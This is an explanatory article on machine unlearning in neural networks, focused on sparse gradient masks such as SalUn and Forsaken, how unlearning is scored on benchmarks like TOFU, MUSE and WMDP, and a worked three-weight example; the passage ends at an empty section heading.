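# Sparse gradient masking for targeted machine unlearning: what it preserves and what it fails to remove

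## What is machine unlearning, and what does a gradient mask do?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a chosen part of what a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. That part might be one person's phone number, the text of a novel, or most of a subject such as virology. The model's other abilities should stay the same. This is hard because a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, with no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could look up and erase. One response is gradient masking, which lets the unlearning procedure change only the weights believed to hold the unwanted knowledge.

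### Why anyone removes knowledge from a model

Privacy law was the first motivation for machine unlearning. Language models memorize parts of their training text and might repeat private details such as social security numbers. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give this example and read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring developers to delete the information in training samples when a user asks. The legal pressure is still unsettled, since Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 but a court later overturned the fine (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

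Copyright is a second motive. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and a model that can recite long stretches of a Harry Potter novel could prompt similar lawsuits. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) adds a third motive, which is to remove hazardous "dual-use" knowledge such as step-by-step instructions for making explosives or pathogens.

A deletion request usually covers specific records, such as a person's profile or a publisher's articles. When the target is a hazardous subject, there is no such list of records to remove. Xu and colleagues note that a fact or capability may derive from records nobody has identified, so the developer has to assemble examples to represent the subject and may well leave out documents from which the model learned the same thing.

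### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

The forget set contains the examples whose influence or knowledge the model should lose. The retain set contains the examples on which its behavior should stay the same. In the simplest experiments, the two sets together make up the whole training set. With a large language model, the retain set is normally a sample, so performance on it reflects only the abilities it covers.

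Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the data without the forget set, so the examples in that set cannot have influenced it. Xu and colleagues describe a strict version of this standard, called exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as retrained weights, and matching outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

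The retrained reference model can still classify examples in the forget set correctly. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained the model. It still labelled about 95% of the removed images correctly, since it had learned from thousands of similar ones. An unlearned model that got all of them wrong would behave less like the retrained model than one that got most of them right. For this reason, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* that a higher forgetting score is not necessarily better.

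Retraining took 43 minutes in that CIFAR-10 experiment, compared with less than 3 for the *SalUn* method. That is manageable, but retraining a large language model is far more expensive. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) argues that the rising cost of training rules out retraining in response to deletion requests, which may keep arriving. Retraining also requires the full original training data. Most research therefore focuses on approximate unlearning, which trains the finished model a little further with an objective meant to undo part of what it learned. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it generally comes without a guarantee.

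### The objectives that masks go with

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on some examples. The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size η, and subtracts the result from the weights to lower the loss.

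Unlearning methods mostly keep this procedure and change the loss. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, where λ sets the weight on preservation. The retain loss is nearly always the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest unlearning method. It reverses training on the forget set by lowering log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a forget-set answer. Log p has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent on its own soon reduces the model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the size of the updates. In a simple linear classifier, an example still contributes a gradient of constant size after the model has forgotten it, so the weights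 keep changing.

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes how the two gradients partly cancel.

Random labelling replaces each correct label in the forget set with a random wrong one, then trains the model normally on the result. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a version that draws new labels on every pass through the data. The loss has a lower bound because the model is trained to predict a specific wrong label.

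Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from the methods that tune chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues keep only the worse answer of each pair and put the forget-set answer in its place. With p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to that answer, the loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting. The formula looks forbidding, but its gradient is just the gradient of ascent multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀ and the factor is 1, which is plain ascent. With β = 1, by the time p has dropped to a tenth of p₀ the factor is about 0.18. The push fades as the example is forgotten, and Zhang and colleagues show in theory that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under ascent.

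SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan and colleagues argue that the comparison wastes effort because NPO keeps suppressing answers that the original model had barely memorized and does too little to suppress those it had memorized well. In the formula given in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), SimNPO replaces log(p/p₀) with the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and subtracts a fixed margin γ inside σ.

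Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, rather than on its final answer. It trains the activations at a chosen layer to move towards a fixed random vector on forget-set text and to match the original model's activations on retain-set text.

### The masked update

None of these losses settles which weights should change. Left alone, the gradient decides, and it will usually have some non-zero entry for almost every weight in the network. A gradient mask takes that decision away from it. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, and the update becomes

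new weights = old weights − η (m ⊙ gradient),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where m has a one, the weight moves just as it would have in that step. Where m has a zero, the weight stays put.

The mask changes which weight values training can reach but leaves the loss unchanged, as Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. If the loss rewards wrong labels at the output, masking will not make it reward the absence of knowledge inside the network. Because the mask leaves the loss alone, it can be added to nearly any objective. Fan and colleagues present *SalUn* as an addition to existing methods and pair it by default with random labelling, while Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combine a mask with gradient difference.

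Under plain gradient descent, the mask keeps the weights it closes at exactly their original values. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A mask that multiplies only the gradient does not stop this shrinkage, so implementations have to switch off weight decay for the closed weights. The mask does not directly protect behaviour, because an output depends on open and closed weights together. A model can therefore lose an ability even though most of the weights behind that ability never changed.

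### An example with three weights

A linear model small enough to work through by hand illustrates both what a gradient mask preserves and what it fails to remove. It is not evidence about large models, whose weights interact through many layers in ways that a linear model cannot reproduce.

The model has weights (2, 1, 1). It multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds up the results. The forget input (1, 1, 0) gives 2 + 1 = 3, which unlearning should push to 0. The retain input (0, 1, 1) gives 1 + 1 = 2, which should stay the same. The forget loss is half the squared distance between the output and 0. Its gradient is the error times the input, 3 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 3, 0).

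An unmasked step of size 0.5 subtracts (1.5, 1.5, 0) and leaves the weights at (0.5, −0.5, 1). The forget output is now 0, but the retain output has dropped from 2 to 0.5 because the second weight affects both outputs.

The mask m = (1, 0, 0) lets the update change only the first weight. The step size is now 1, because one weight must make the change that would otherwise be split between two. The weights become (−1, 1, 1). The forget output falls to 0 while the retain output stays at 2, which is the reason for using a mask.

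Suppose someone later trains the model on a related input, (1, 0, 0), with the answer 2. Only the first weight affects the output for that input, so training brings it back to 2 and leaves the others alone. The masked model now has its original weights again and gives 3 on the forget input. The unmasked model has weights (2, −0.5, 1) and gives 1.5, because half of the damage was in a weight that the later training didn't change. Concentrating the change in one weight protected the retain output but also made the change easy to reverse.

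The table sets these outcomes beside a few others that are worth working out.

| Procedure | Weights | Forget output | Retain output | Forget output after later training on (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Forget loss, no mask | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Forget loss, first weight open | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Forget loss, second weight open | (2, −2, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
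| Forget and retain losses together, no mask | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained from zero on the retain input alone | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Opening the second weight instead of the first is the worst choice for the retain output, which ends at −1. The forget gradient's entries for the two weights are both 3, so any rule that ranks weights by the size of the forget gradient ranks them equally. The retain input uses the second weight but not the first, so a rule needs information about what to keep in order to choose between them better than at random.

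In the fifth row, many small unmasked steps on the forget and retain losses together also end with outputs of 0 and 2, by adjusting all three weights. A retain loss can therefore preserve outputs without a mask, at least for inputs in the retain set.

The last row shows the retrained reference model, which was never trained on the forget input. It outputs 1 on that input, not 0, and still reaches 3 after training on the related input. The masked model's return to 3 therefore does not by itself prove that it had kept any of the knowledge. Showing that requires checking whether the knowledge comes back faster or more fully than it would in a model that never had it, a comparison Dorna and colleagues include in their tests.

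### Pruning, deletion and low-rank adapters

Several other techniques also single out some weights or economize on them, and the vocabulary overlaps badly.

Pruning applies a mask to the weights themselves, so the pruned network is m ⊙ weights. A zero in a pruning mask sets the weight to zero, whereas a zero in a gradient mask keeps the weight at its trained value. Engineers prune mainly to reduce the compute a model needs to run, and the simplest method removes the weights of smallest magnitude in the hope of preserving accuracy. Jia and colleagues, however, use pruning to prepare a model for unlearning. They prune first, then run an unlearning method on the pruned network, and find that the result is closer to the retrained reference. *SalUn* was partly a reaction to this approach. Fan and colleagues wanted to focus on particular weights without having to deliver a pruned model, which sometimes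 performed worse in their tests.

Deleting weights means setting the ones that hold the target to zero, without using an unlearning loss. In the example, deleting the first weight gives (0, 1, 1), which matches the retrained reference. The masked update overshoots to (−1, 1, 1) because its loss is minimized at an output of 0. Deletion works this well here only because the first weight does not affect the output for the retain input. Few weights in an ordinary network are likely to meet this condition, so some researchers use masks during pretraining to create weights that are safe to delete.

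A low-rank adapter limits the rank of the change to a weight matrix, whereas a mask limits which weights change. The usual form, LoRA, freezes the matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536 trainable numbers, but the product can change every entry. A mask with the same number of open weights would change only 65,536 entries, in any pattern. Like a mask, an adapter can be chosen separately from the objective. Xu and colleagues stress this separation and point to experiments that hold the loss fixed while varying the low-rank design.

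### Mask density and granularity

Mask density is the share of weights that the mask allows to change, which is one third in the example. Papers more often use the term sparsity, but with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues call a model 95% sparse when they have removed 95% of its weights, whereas Habbati and colleagues use a sparsity of 0.1 to mean that 10% of the weights can change and the rest are frozen. *SalUn* sets its threshold at the median gradient size, so half of the weights can change, and at 50% the two usages give the same number.

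A low-density mask can still produce a large update, because with fewer weights free to change, each may have to move further to reach the same loss. In the example, the masked update moved one weight by 3, while the unmasked update moved two weights by 1.5 each, a Euclidean distance of about 2.1.

Granularity is the size of the unit that a mask freezes or leaves trainable as a whole. The finest unit is a single weight. A coarser mask treats a neuron as one unit, so all the weights feeding into it are frozen or trainable together. Even coarser masks treat a whole layer, or a module within a layer such as an attention block, as one unit. MemFlex, one of the methods that Boglioni and colleagues test, confines its updates to whole modules.

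If an entire layer is frozen, the program can skip computing the gradients of its weights, but with a per-weight mask it must compute the full gradient and then multiply most of it by zero. It must also store the mask. When Boglioni and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion weights with several masks at once, storing each mask separately took too much memory, so they packed the masks into one 32-bit number per weight, which can hold up to 32 masks at one bit each.

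A mask that selects individual weights can in principle avoid those the retain set needs, whereas a mask that selects a whole layer includes every weight in it. But the finer mask depends on judging each weight correctly from a forget set that may hold only a few hundred examples. Masks with the same density, meaning the fraction of weights they leave open to updates, can also permit very different changes to the model. In a network of 32 equal layers, a mask that opens one complete layer and a mask that opens randomly scattered weights across all 32 can both have a density of about 3%.

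## How is it measured whether the target is gone and the rest is kept?

Researchers have to test the finished model to find out whether the target knowledge is gone, because mask density does not show this. They can examine the model's answers, activations or weights, or try to restore the knowledge and see how much returns, but these tests often give conflicting results.

### Where forgetting can be tested

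The easiest test is to ask the model questions about the forget set. Passing shows only that the model's outputs no longer reveal the answers to those questions as worded. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Translation can have a similar effect. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forgetting in one language does not necessarily carry over to others and may even reinforce harmful content in them.

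To test for representation-level forgetting, researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to recover the target from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model still contains the information, even if it never appears in an answer. A failed probe doesn't prove removal, because a different kind of probe might still succeed. Few evaluations include this test. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, finds that evaluations still rely on proxy scores and do not verify removal from internal representations.

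Comparing the weights before and after unlearning shows exactly which ones a method changed. A localization precision score can show whether those were the right weights, but only in a model where researchers know which weights hold the knowledge. Even changing the right weights does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since later training can change them back, as in the three-weight example.

In a recovery test, researchers train, compress or attack the unlearned model and check whether the target returns. If it doesn't, the test shows only that those particular attempts failed to recover it. The target's return is not conclusive evidence that it was still in the model, because the attempt can itself teach the model the answer.

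### Scores for image classifiers

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) notes that unlearning experiments on images often remove either a whole class or a sample of images. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the unlearned model still labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Researchers usually also measure accuracy on new test images, because a model can keep labelling its training images correctly while getting worse at unfamiliar ones.

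The right value of forget accuracy depends on what the forget set contains. If it is a random sample, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained reference still classifies most of the removed images correctly. If it is the entire class of ships, the reference was trained without ships and almost never predicts that class, so its forget accuracy is close to zero.

Membership inference tests whether an outsider could tell that a given image was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so a simple attack guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. After good unlearning, the attack should do no better on the forget set than on images the model never saw. An abnormally high loss also reveals which images someone tried to remove.

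The gap to the retrained reference combines these scores. For each one, the researcher takes the absolute difference between the unlearned model and the reference, then averages the differences:

gap = (|ΔForget| + |ΔRetain| + |ΔTest| + |ΔMembership|) / 4.

A gap of zero means the two models agree on four averages, but they may still make different mistakes on individual images and have different activations. The organizers of a 2023 unlearning competition proposed a stricter procedure that compares the distributions of outputs on each example across more than 500 copies of the model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) judged this procedure infeasible for language models.

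### Benchmarks for language models

TOFU avoids full retraining by using invented people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned a language model on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts appear nowhere else, fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors produces a retrained reference with little compute.

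The main forgetting score, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio. For each question, this ratio is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, after adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value above the usual threshold of 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two distributions.

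This number is awkward for ranking methods because it depends on the size of the forget set. The smallest set has 40 questions and the largest has 400, and a test on 40 questions will miss differences that a test on 400 would detect. That makes 0.05 easier to reach on the smallest set, but none of the four baseline methods reached it there. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

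TOFU measures utility on the other fictitious authors, on real authors and on general facts. Each group gets three scores: the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct text appears in the answer in the same order. Maini and colleagues combine the nine scores with a harmonic mean so that a single very low score sharply lowers the result. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

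*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses real text, taken from BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It fine-tunes models that had not previously trained on this material, so it too can build a reference. One score uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's continuation of a passage's opening with the original text. Another compares the model's answers to questions about the passage with the correct answers. Utility is the question-answering score on the retain set, which for the books is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. Utility fell as the forget set grew and as deletion requests arrived one after another.

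An unlearning method can lower one forgetting score much more than another. On the news articles, NPO with a retain loss cut the verbatim score from 58.4 to 1.2 but the question-answering score only from 63.9 to 54.6, which means the model lost the wording but kept most of the facts. The retrained reference scored 20.8 on the verbatim test and 33.1 on question answering. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both, and also on the retain questions.

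MUSE also has a privacy score,

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference,

where AUC is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. It is near 0 for the original model and was 0.47 for the news reference. A strongly negative privacy score means the passages still look familiar, and a strongly positive one means they look suspiciously unfamiliar. NPO with a retain loss scored about +106%, so an attacker could pick out the "forgotten" articles by their unusually high loss.

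*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge in ordinary pretrained chat models. WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so the usual goal is accuracy near 25%, the result of guessing. That goal is a convention. WMDP has no retrained reference, so nobody knows how well a model trained without the hazardous texts would do from general biology alone.

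MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, is used to test what the model retains. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security as the subjects used for this test. These are closer to the target than MMLU as a whole, where losses in virology can go unnoticed among questions on law or history.

### Exact memorization and extraction strength

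The OpenUnlearning suite brings TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one code base with nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics. Two of the metrics measure how much of a known answer the model can reproduce.

Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the question and the correct preceding tokens. If the model mispredicts only the third and seventh tokens of a ten-token answer, its exact memorization is 0.8.

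Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where n is the length of the answer and k is the number of opening tokens a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. In the same example, the model gets the seventh token wrong and the last three right, so the tester must supply seven tokens and extraction strength is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. Because only the last mistake counts, a model that missed just the tenth token would score 0.9 on exact memorization and 0 on extraction strength. That 0 is reasonable if the token carries the fact but misleading if it is a full stop.

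In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested metrics by disturbing unlearned models in four ways, including further training and jailbreak prompts. They compared each metric's scores before and after the disturbance, and chose extraction strength because its scores stayed closest to proportional.

Dorna and colleagues also chose extraction strength, using a different method. They trained 30 models with the target facts and 30 without, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The truth ratio scored highest at 0.95, while extraction strength scored 0.92, exact memorization 0.90 and ROUGE 0.79. But the truth ratio was much less stable when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set, and extraction strength ranked first overall. These results support preferring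 extraction strength but don't prove that it works everywhere, because they come from one model with a billion weights and one TOFU task.

A model can also score low and still plainly leak the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about the language an author writes in. Unlearning lowered the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

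### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

One method Lee and colleagues tested trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. On the news articles, it had the best retain score of all eight methods, 55.8 compared with 55.2 before unlearning. But its question-answering score on the forget set also rose, from 63.9 to 66.2, so it had kept the target along with the rest.

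A masked method can look harmless for the same reason, since with few weights open to updates, a given number of steps at a given step size may change the model less. The figures in this table are invented to show the problem.

| Invented example | Training steps | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Masked | 100 | 70% | 79% |
| Unmasked | 100 | 30% | 70% |
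| Unmasked, stopped early | 25 | 70% | 80% |
| Masked, trained longer | 400 | 30% | 66% |

In this invented example, the mask slightly worsens retain accuracy when the two methods are compared at equal forget accuracy. At 70% forget accuracy, the unmasked model has lost no retain accuracy, and at 30% it has lost ten points while the masked model has lost fourteen. If a paper reported only the results after 100 steps each, the mask would appear to spare other knowledge, because the masked model has lost one point by then and the unmasked model ten. Those two results can't show whether the mask helps, since they could be the same in another example where it does.

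Researchers can instead compare how much methods forget when their performance on the retained data is equal. Wang and colleagues do this by mixing the unlearned weights with the original ones until that performance returns to a chosen level. In their example, gradient ascent removed more of the target while NPO preserved more of the rest, so neither was clearly better. After they matched retention, NPO left less of the target. *GRU* (2025) applies the procedure at several retention levels, such as 85%, 90% and 95%.

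Mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models suits masked methods, because a weight the mask keeps fixed has the same value in both models and in any mixture. But mixing can only weaken an update, so a masked model that removed little of the target needs more training or larger steps before the comparison is useful.

When a retrained reference model exists, an unlearned model should match its level of forgetting. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, far above the reference's 0.31, and this excess reduced its privacy score to almost zero. SimNPO scored 0.32 for forgetting and ranked first overall. Dorna and colleagues add that combining the scores in other ways produces very different rankings.

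### Overlap between the forget and retain sets

All these comparisons depend on a retain set that can reveal damage. Thaker and colleagues examined 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. Real questions can concern both what should be forgotten and what should be kept. For example, botulinum toxin is a potential weapon and, as Botox, a treatment for migraine.

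Damage tends to be worst for knowledge closely related to the target. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten fictitious authors, scores on the other fictitious authors dropped sharply, scores on real authors dropped less, and scores on general facts hardly dropped. A mask that preserves only knowledge unrelated to the target would therefore score very well if the retain set covered only such knowledge.

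*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested overlap by putting a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and also asks for the name of a kingdom in another children's series. The researchers scored how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived. For gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.31 when they asked the retain question alone and 0.14 when they asked both. On WMDP, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

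Some of that drop may not come from unlearning, because any model has to divide its reply between two questions. The main results include no matching score for the original model on the paired prompts, so the drop is an upper estimate of the harm from unlearning.

In a second experiment, with a cleaner baseline, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget data, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for a model unlearned with RMU. It barely changed for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, so only some methods have this weakness.

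Overlap can also make unlearning look less successful than it was. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on a few hundred of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about authors it had never encountered. The model had no knowledge of those authors to recover, so the gain must have come from patterns that the questions share. The same patterns could explain why an unlearned model improves on the forget set after training on the retain set.

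A higher score after a prompt attack is also not, by itself, evidence of hidden knowledge. An earlier attack had searched for a 100-token prefix that brought an unlearned model to about 55% on WMDP biology. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, while storing enough answers for that score takes about 1,430. The prefix therefore has room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contains them. They then built a prefix using a small model that had memorized the test and gave it to the original version of that model, which had not undergone any unlearning. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have supplied answers or only helped with the format.

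The answer format affects the result just as much. One attack produced 53.9% accuracy when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when they had the model write out its answer. They recommend that evaluators report results in several formats and limit how much information an attack may introduce.

### What the benchmark authors have changed

Some of this criticism comes from the benchmarks' own makers, since three of the people who wrote the paper by Feng and colleagues also wrote TOFU. The original benchmark papers also included warnings. Thaker and colleagues quote the WMDP paper's warning that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", and name several papers that did this.

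OpenUnlearning, which also shares three authors with TOFU, fixes specific problems in the earlier benchmarks. TOFU had reused its training questions as test questions, so Dorna and colleagues tested on paraphrases. They generated new fictitious authors as unseen data for membership inference, replaced the older starting models with Llama 3 models of three sizes, and added exact memorization and extraction strength to both TOFU and MUSE. They also measured recovery against the retrained reference, which partly answers the objection about shared patterns, because whatever a model learns from the extra training should show up in the reference too.

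Benchmarks still divide questions into those to forget and those to retain. Dorna and colleagues concede that this division needs more scrutiny and that critics have called these benchmarks weak measures of progress. *CALIBURN*, a method from February 2026, still uses such benchmarks, measuring forgetting with MUSE's protocol and WMDP and general ability with MMLU.

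## How are weights selected from the data to be forgotten?

The simplest selection rules use only the forget set. They score each weight by its saliency, usually the size of its gradient on the examples to be forgotten, and let only the highest-scoring weights change. If a small change to a weight would strongly affect the model's answers on those examples, the weight probably helps produce those answers. It may also help produce other answers, which can't be determined from the forget-set gradient, as in the three-weight example. Most methods that select weights this way still use retained data elsewhere, usually in the loss.

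### Forsaken's learned mask gradients

*Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method called Forsaken, which trains a list of numbers μ, one per weight, called mask gradients. Each step subtracts a multiple of μ from the weights. Unlike a mask that only selects which weights may move, μ also sets how far each weight moves, because its entries can take any value.

Forsaken chooses μ to minimize

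KL(outputs on the forget set, target outputs) + λ · Σ ωᵢ|μᵢ|.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The target outputs are the model's average predictions on examples it never trained on, so the aim is to make the forget set look unfamiliar, not to make the answers wrong. The second term penalizes every weight change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ωᵢ is the average absolute gradient of weight i on a sample of retained data smaller than 1% of the training set. It increases the penalty for changing weights that other examples depend on.

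Liu and colleagues measured success by a forgetting rate, the net share of forget-set examples that a membership inference attack classified as training data before unlearning but not afterwards. In one experiment, they added 200 photographs from another collection to CIFAR-10 under wrong labels, such as skirts labelled as birds, and then tried to remove them. Forsaken reached a forgetting rate of 98.3% in 16 seconds. Retraining took 18 minutes and reached only 94.9%, because a network can assign high confidence to an image it was not trained on. Forsaken therefore forgot slightly too much compared with the retrained reference.

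Including ω, which draws on the small retained sample for information about what to keep, helped Forsaken forget considerably more at a similar loss of test accuracy. With ω left out and λ at 1, Forsaken reached a forgetting rate of 87.8% and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. With ω included and λ at 10, it reached 98.3% and lost 3.3 points.

### SalUn, step by step

SalUn replaced the learned list with a fixed one. Fan and colleagues compute and use it in four steps:

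1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss, averaged over the forget set, at the original weights.
2. Take the absolute value of each entry. Set the mask to one where it is at least γ and to zero elsewhere. The default γ is the median, which opens half of the weights.
3. Apply random labelling to the forget set and mix the relabelled images with the retain set.
4. Train on the mixture for ten passes, multiplying each gradient by the same mask.

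Because step 2 discards the sign, gradient ascent and ordinary training on the forget set would produce the same mask. SalUn computes the mask only once, before any unlearning, so it does not add other weights if they become important during training.

Averaging gradients before taking absolute values, rather than after, can change which weights are selected. Suppose two forget-set images have gradients of +5 and −5 for one weight, and +1 and +1 for another. SalUn averages first, which gives 0 and 1, so it ranks the second weight higher even though the first matters far more to each image. Forsaken's ω takes absolute values first and would rank the first weight higher.

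The mask depends only on the forget set, but step 4 also trains on the retain set. A SalUn model that keeps its other abilities therefore does so partly because of the loss.

### What the mask changed on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues tested the mask with four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One of them, influence unlearning, estimates how the weights would change if the forget set were left out of the training loss. The table gives their results for forgetting a random tenth of the training images, with average gaps from the retrained reference in percentage points.

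| Unlearning method | Average gap, no mask | Average gap, mask | Retain accuracy, no mask | Retain accuracy, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 1.15 | 99.67% | 99.62% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 3.78 | 2.37 | 99.88% | 96.06% |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 99.20% | 94.92% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 | 99.50% | 99.44% |

SalUn, which is random labelling with the mask, had a gap of 1.15, the smallest of any method in the comparison. Nearly all of the improvement over plain random labelling came from the membership attack score. The attack classed 37.4% of the forgotten images as never seen after plain random labelling and 14.4% after SalUn, compared with 12.9% for the retrained reference. The mask did not bring forget accuracy closer to the reference's 94.8%. Forget accuracy was 2.4 points too low without the mask (92.4%) and 2.4 points too high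 with it (97.2%).

The mask did not raise retain accuracy for any of the four methods, and it lowered it by about four points for two of them, which is odd for a technique meant to preserve other knowledge. However, the masked and unmasked versions did not forget equal amounts. Fine-tuning without a mask left forget accuracy at 99.4%, so it had removed almost nothing, while the masked version reduced it to 94.7%. The figures support the claim that the mask helped these methods imitate retraining, but they don't show that it protected the retain set. They also don't show that these particular weights mattered, which would require a comparison with random masks.

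The trade-off is clearer when half of the training images are forgotten. SalUn's average gap was 2.65, compared with 6.65 for random labelling without a mask. But its retain accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 99.6%, and its test accuracy was two points lower. Its membership score again offset both losses in the average.

When the forget set was a whole class, SalUn had a gap of 0.56, compared with 3.20 for random labelling without the mask. Jia and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero, also had a gap of 0.56, so the gradient mask had no advantage on this task over a technique related to pruning.

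Fan and colleagues also tried a softer version without a fixed mask. It trains all the weights but, after each step, moves each one back towards its original value by a set amount, or resets it if it has changed by less than that. This penalizes the total size of the change, much as Forsaken did. The softer version's gap was 2.19 when forgetting a tenth of the images and 4.30 when forgetting half. They suspect that it did worse than the fixed mask because it doesn't strictly keep weights from changing.

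### SalUn on image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Fan and colleagues train the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to a different one, because there is no class label to scramble. They also continue ordinary training on the retained classes.

SalUn removed ten classes, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. When the model was prompted for the forgotten class, an image classifier found that an average of 99.8% of the pictures did not show it. Two earlier methods, Erased Stable Diffusion and Forget-Me-Not, scored 99.4% and 42.5%. Image quality for the other classes was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. The average FID was 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for Erased Stable Diffusion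 and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not, although Erased Stable Diffusion had a lower FID than SalUn for four of the ten classes.

In another test, the model was trained with SalUn to treat a prompt for a nude person as a prompt for a clothed one. Of the models compared, it then produced the fewest images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts.

Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so these experiments have no retrained model for comparison. They also test only what the model generates in response to prompts.

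### How density decides the outcome

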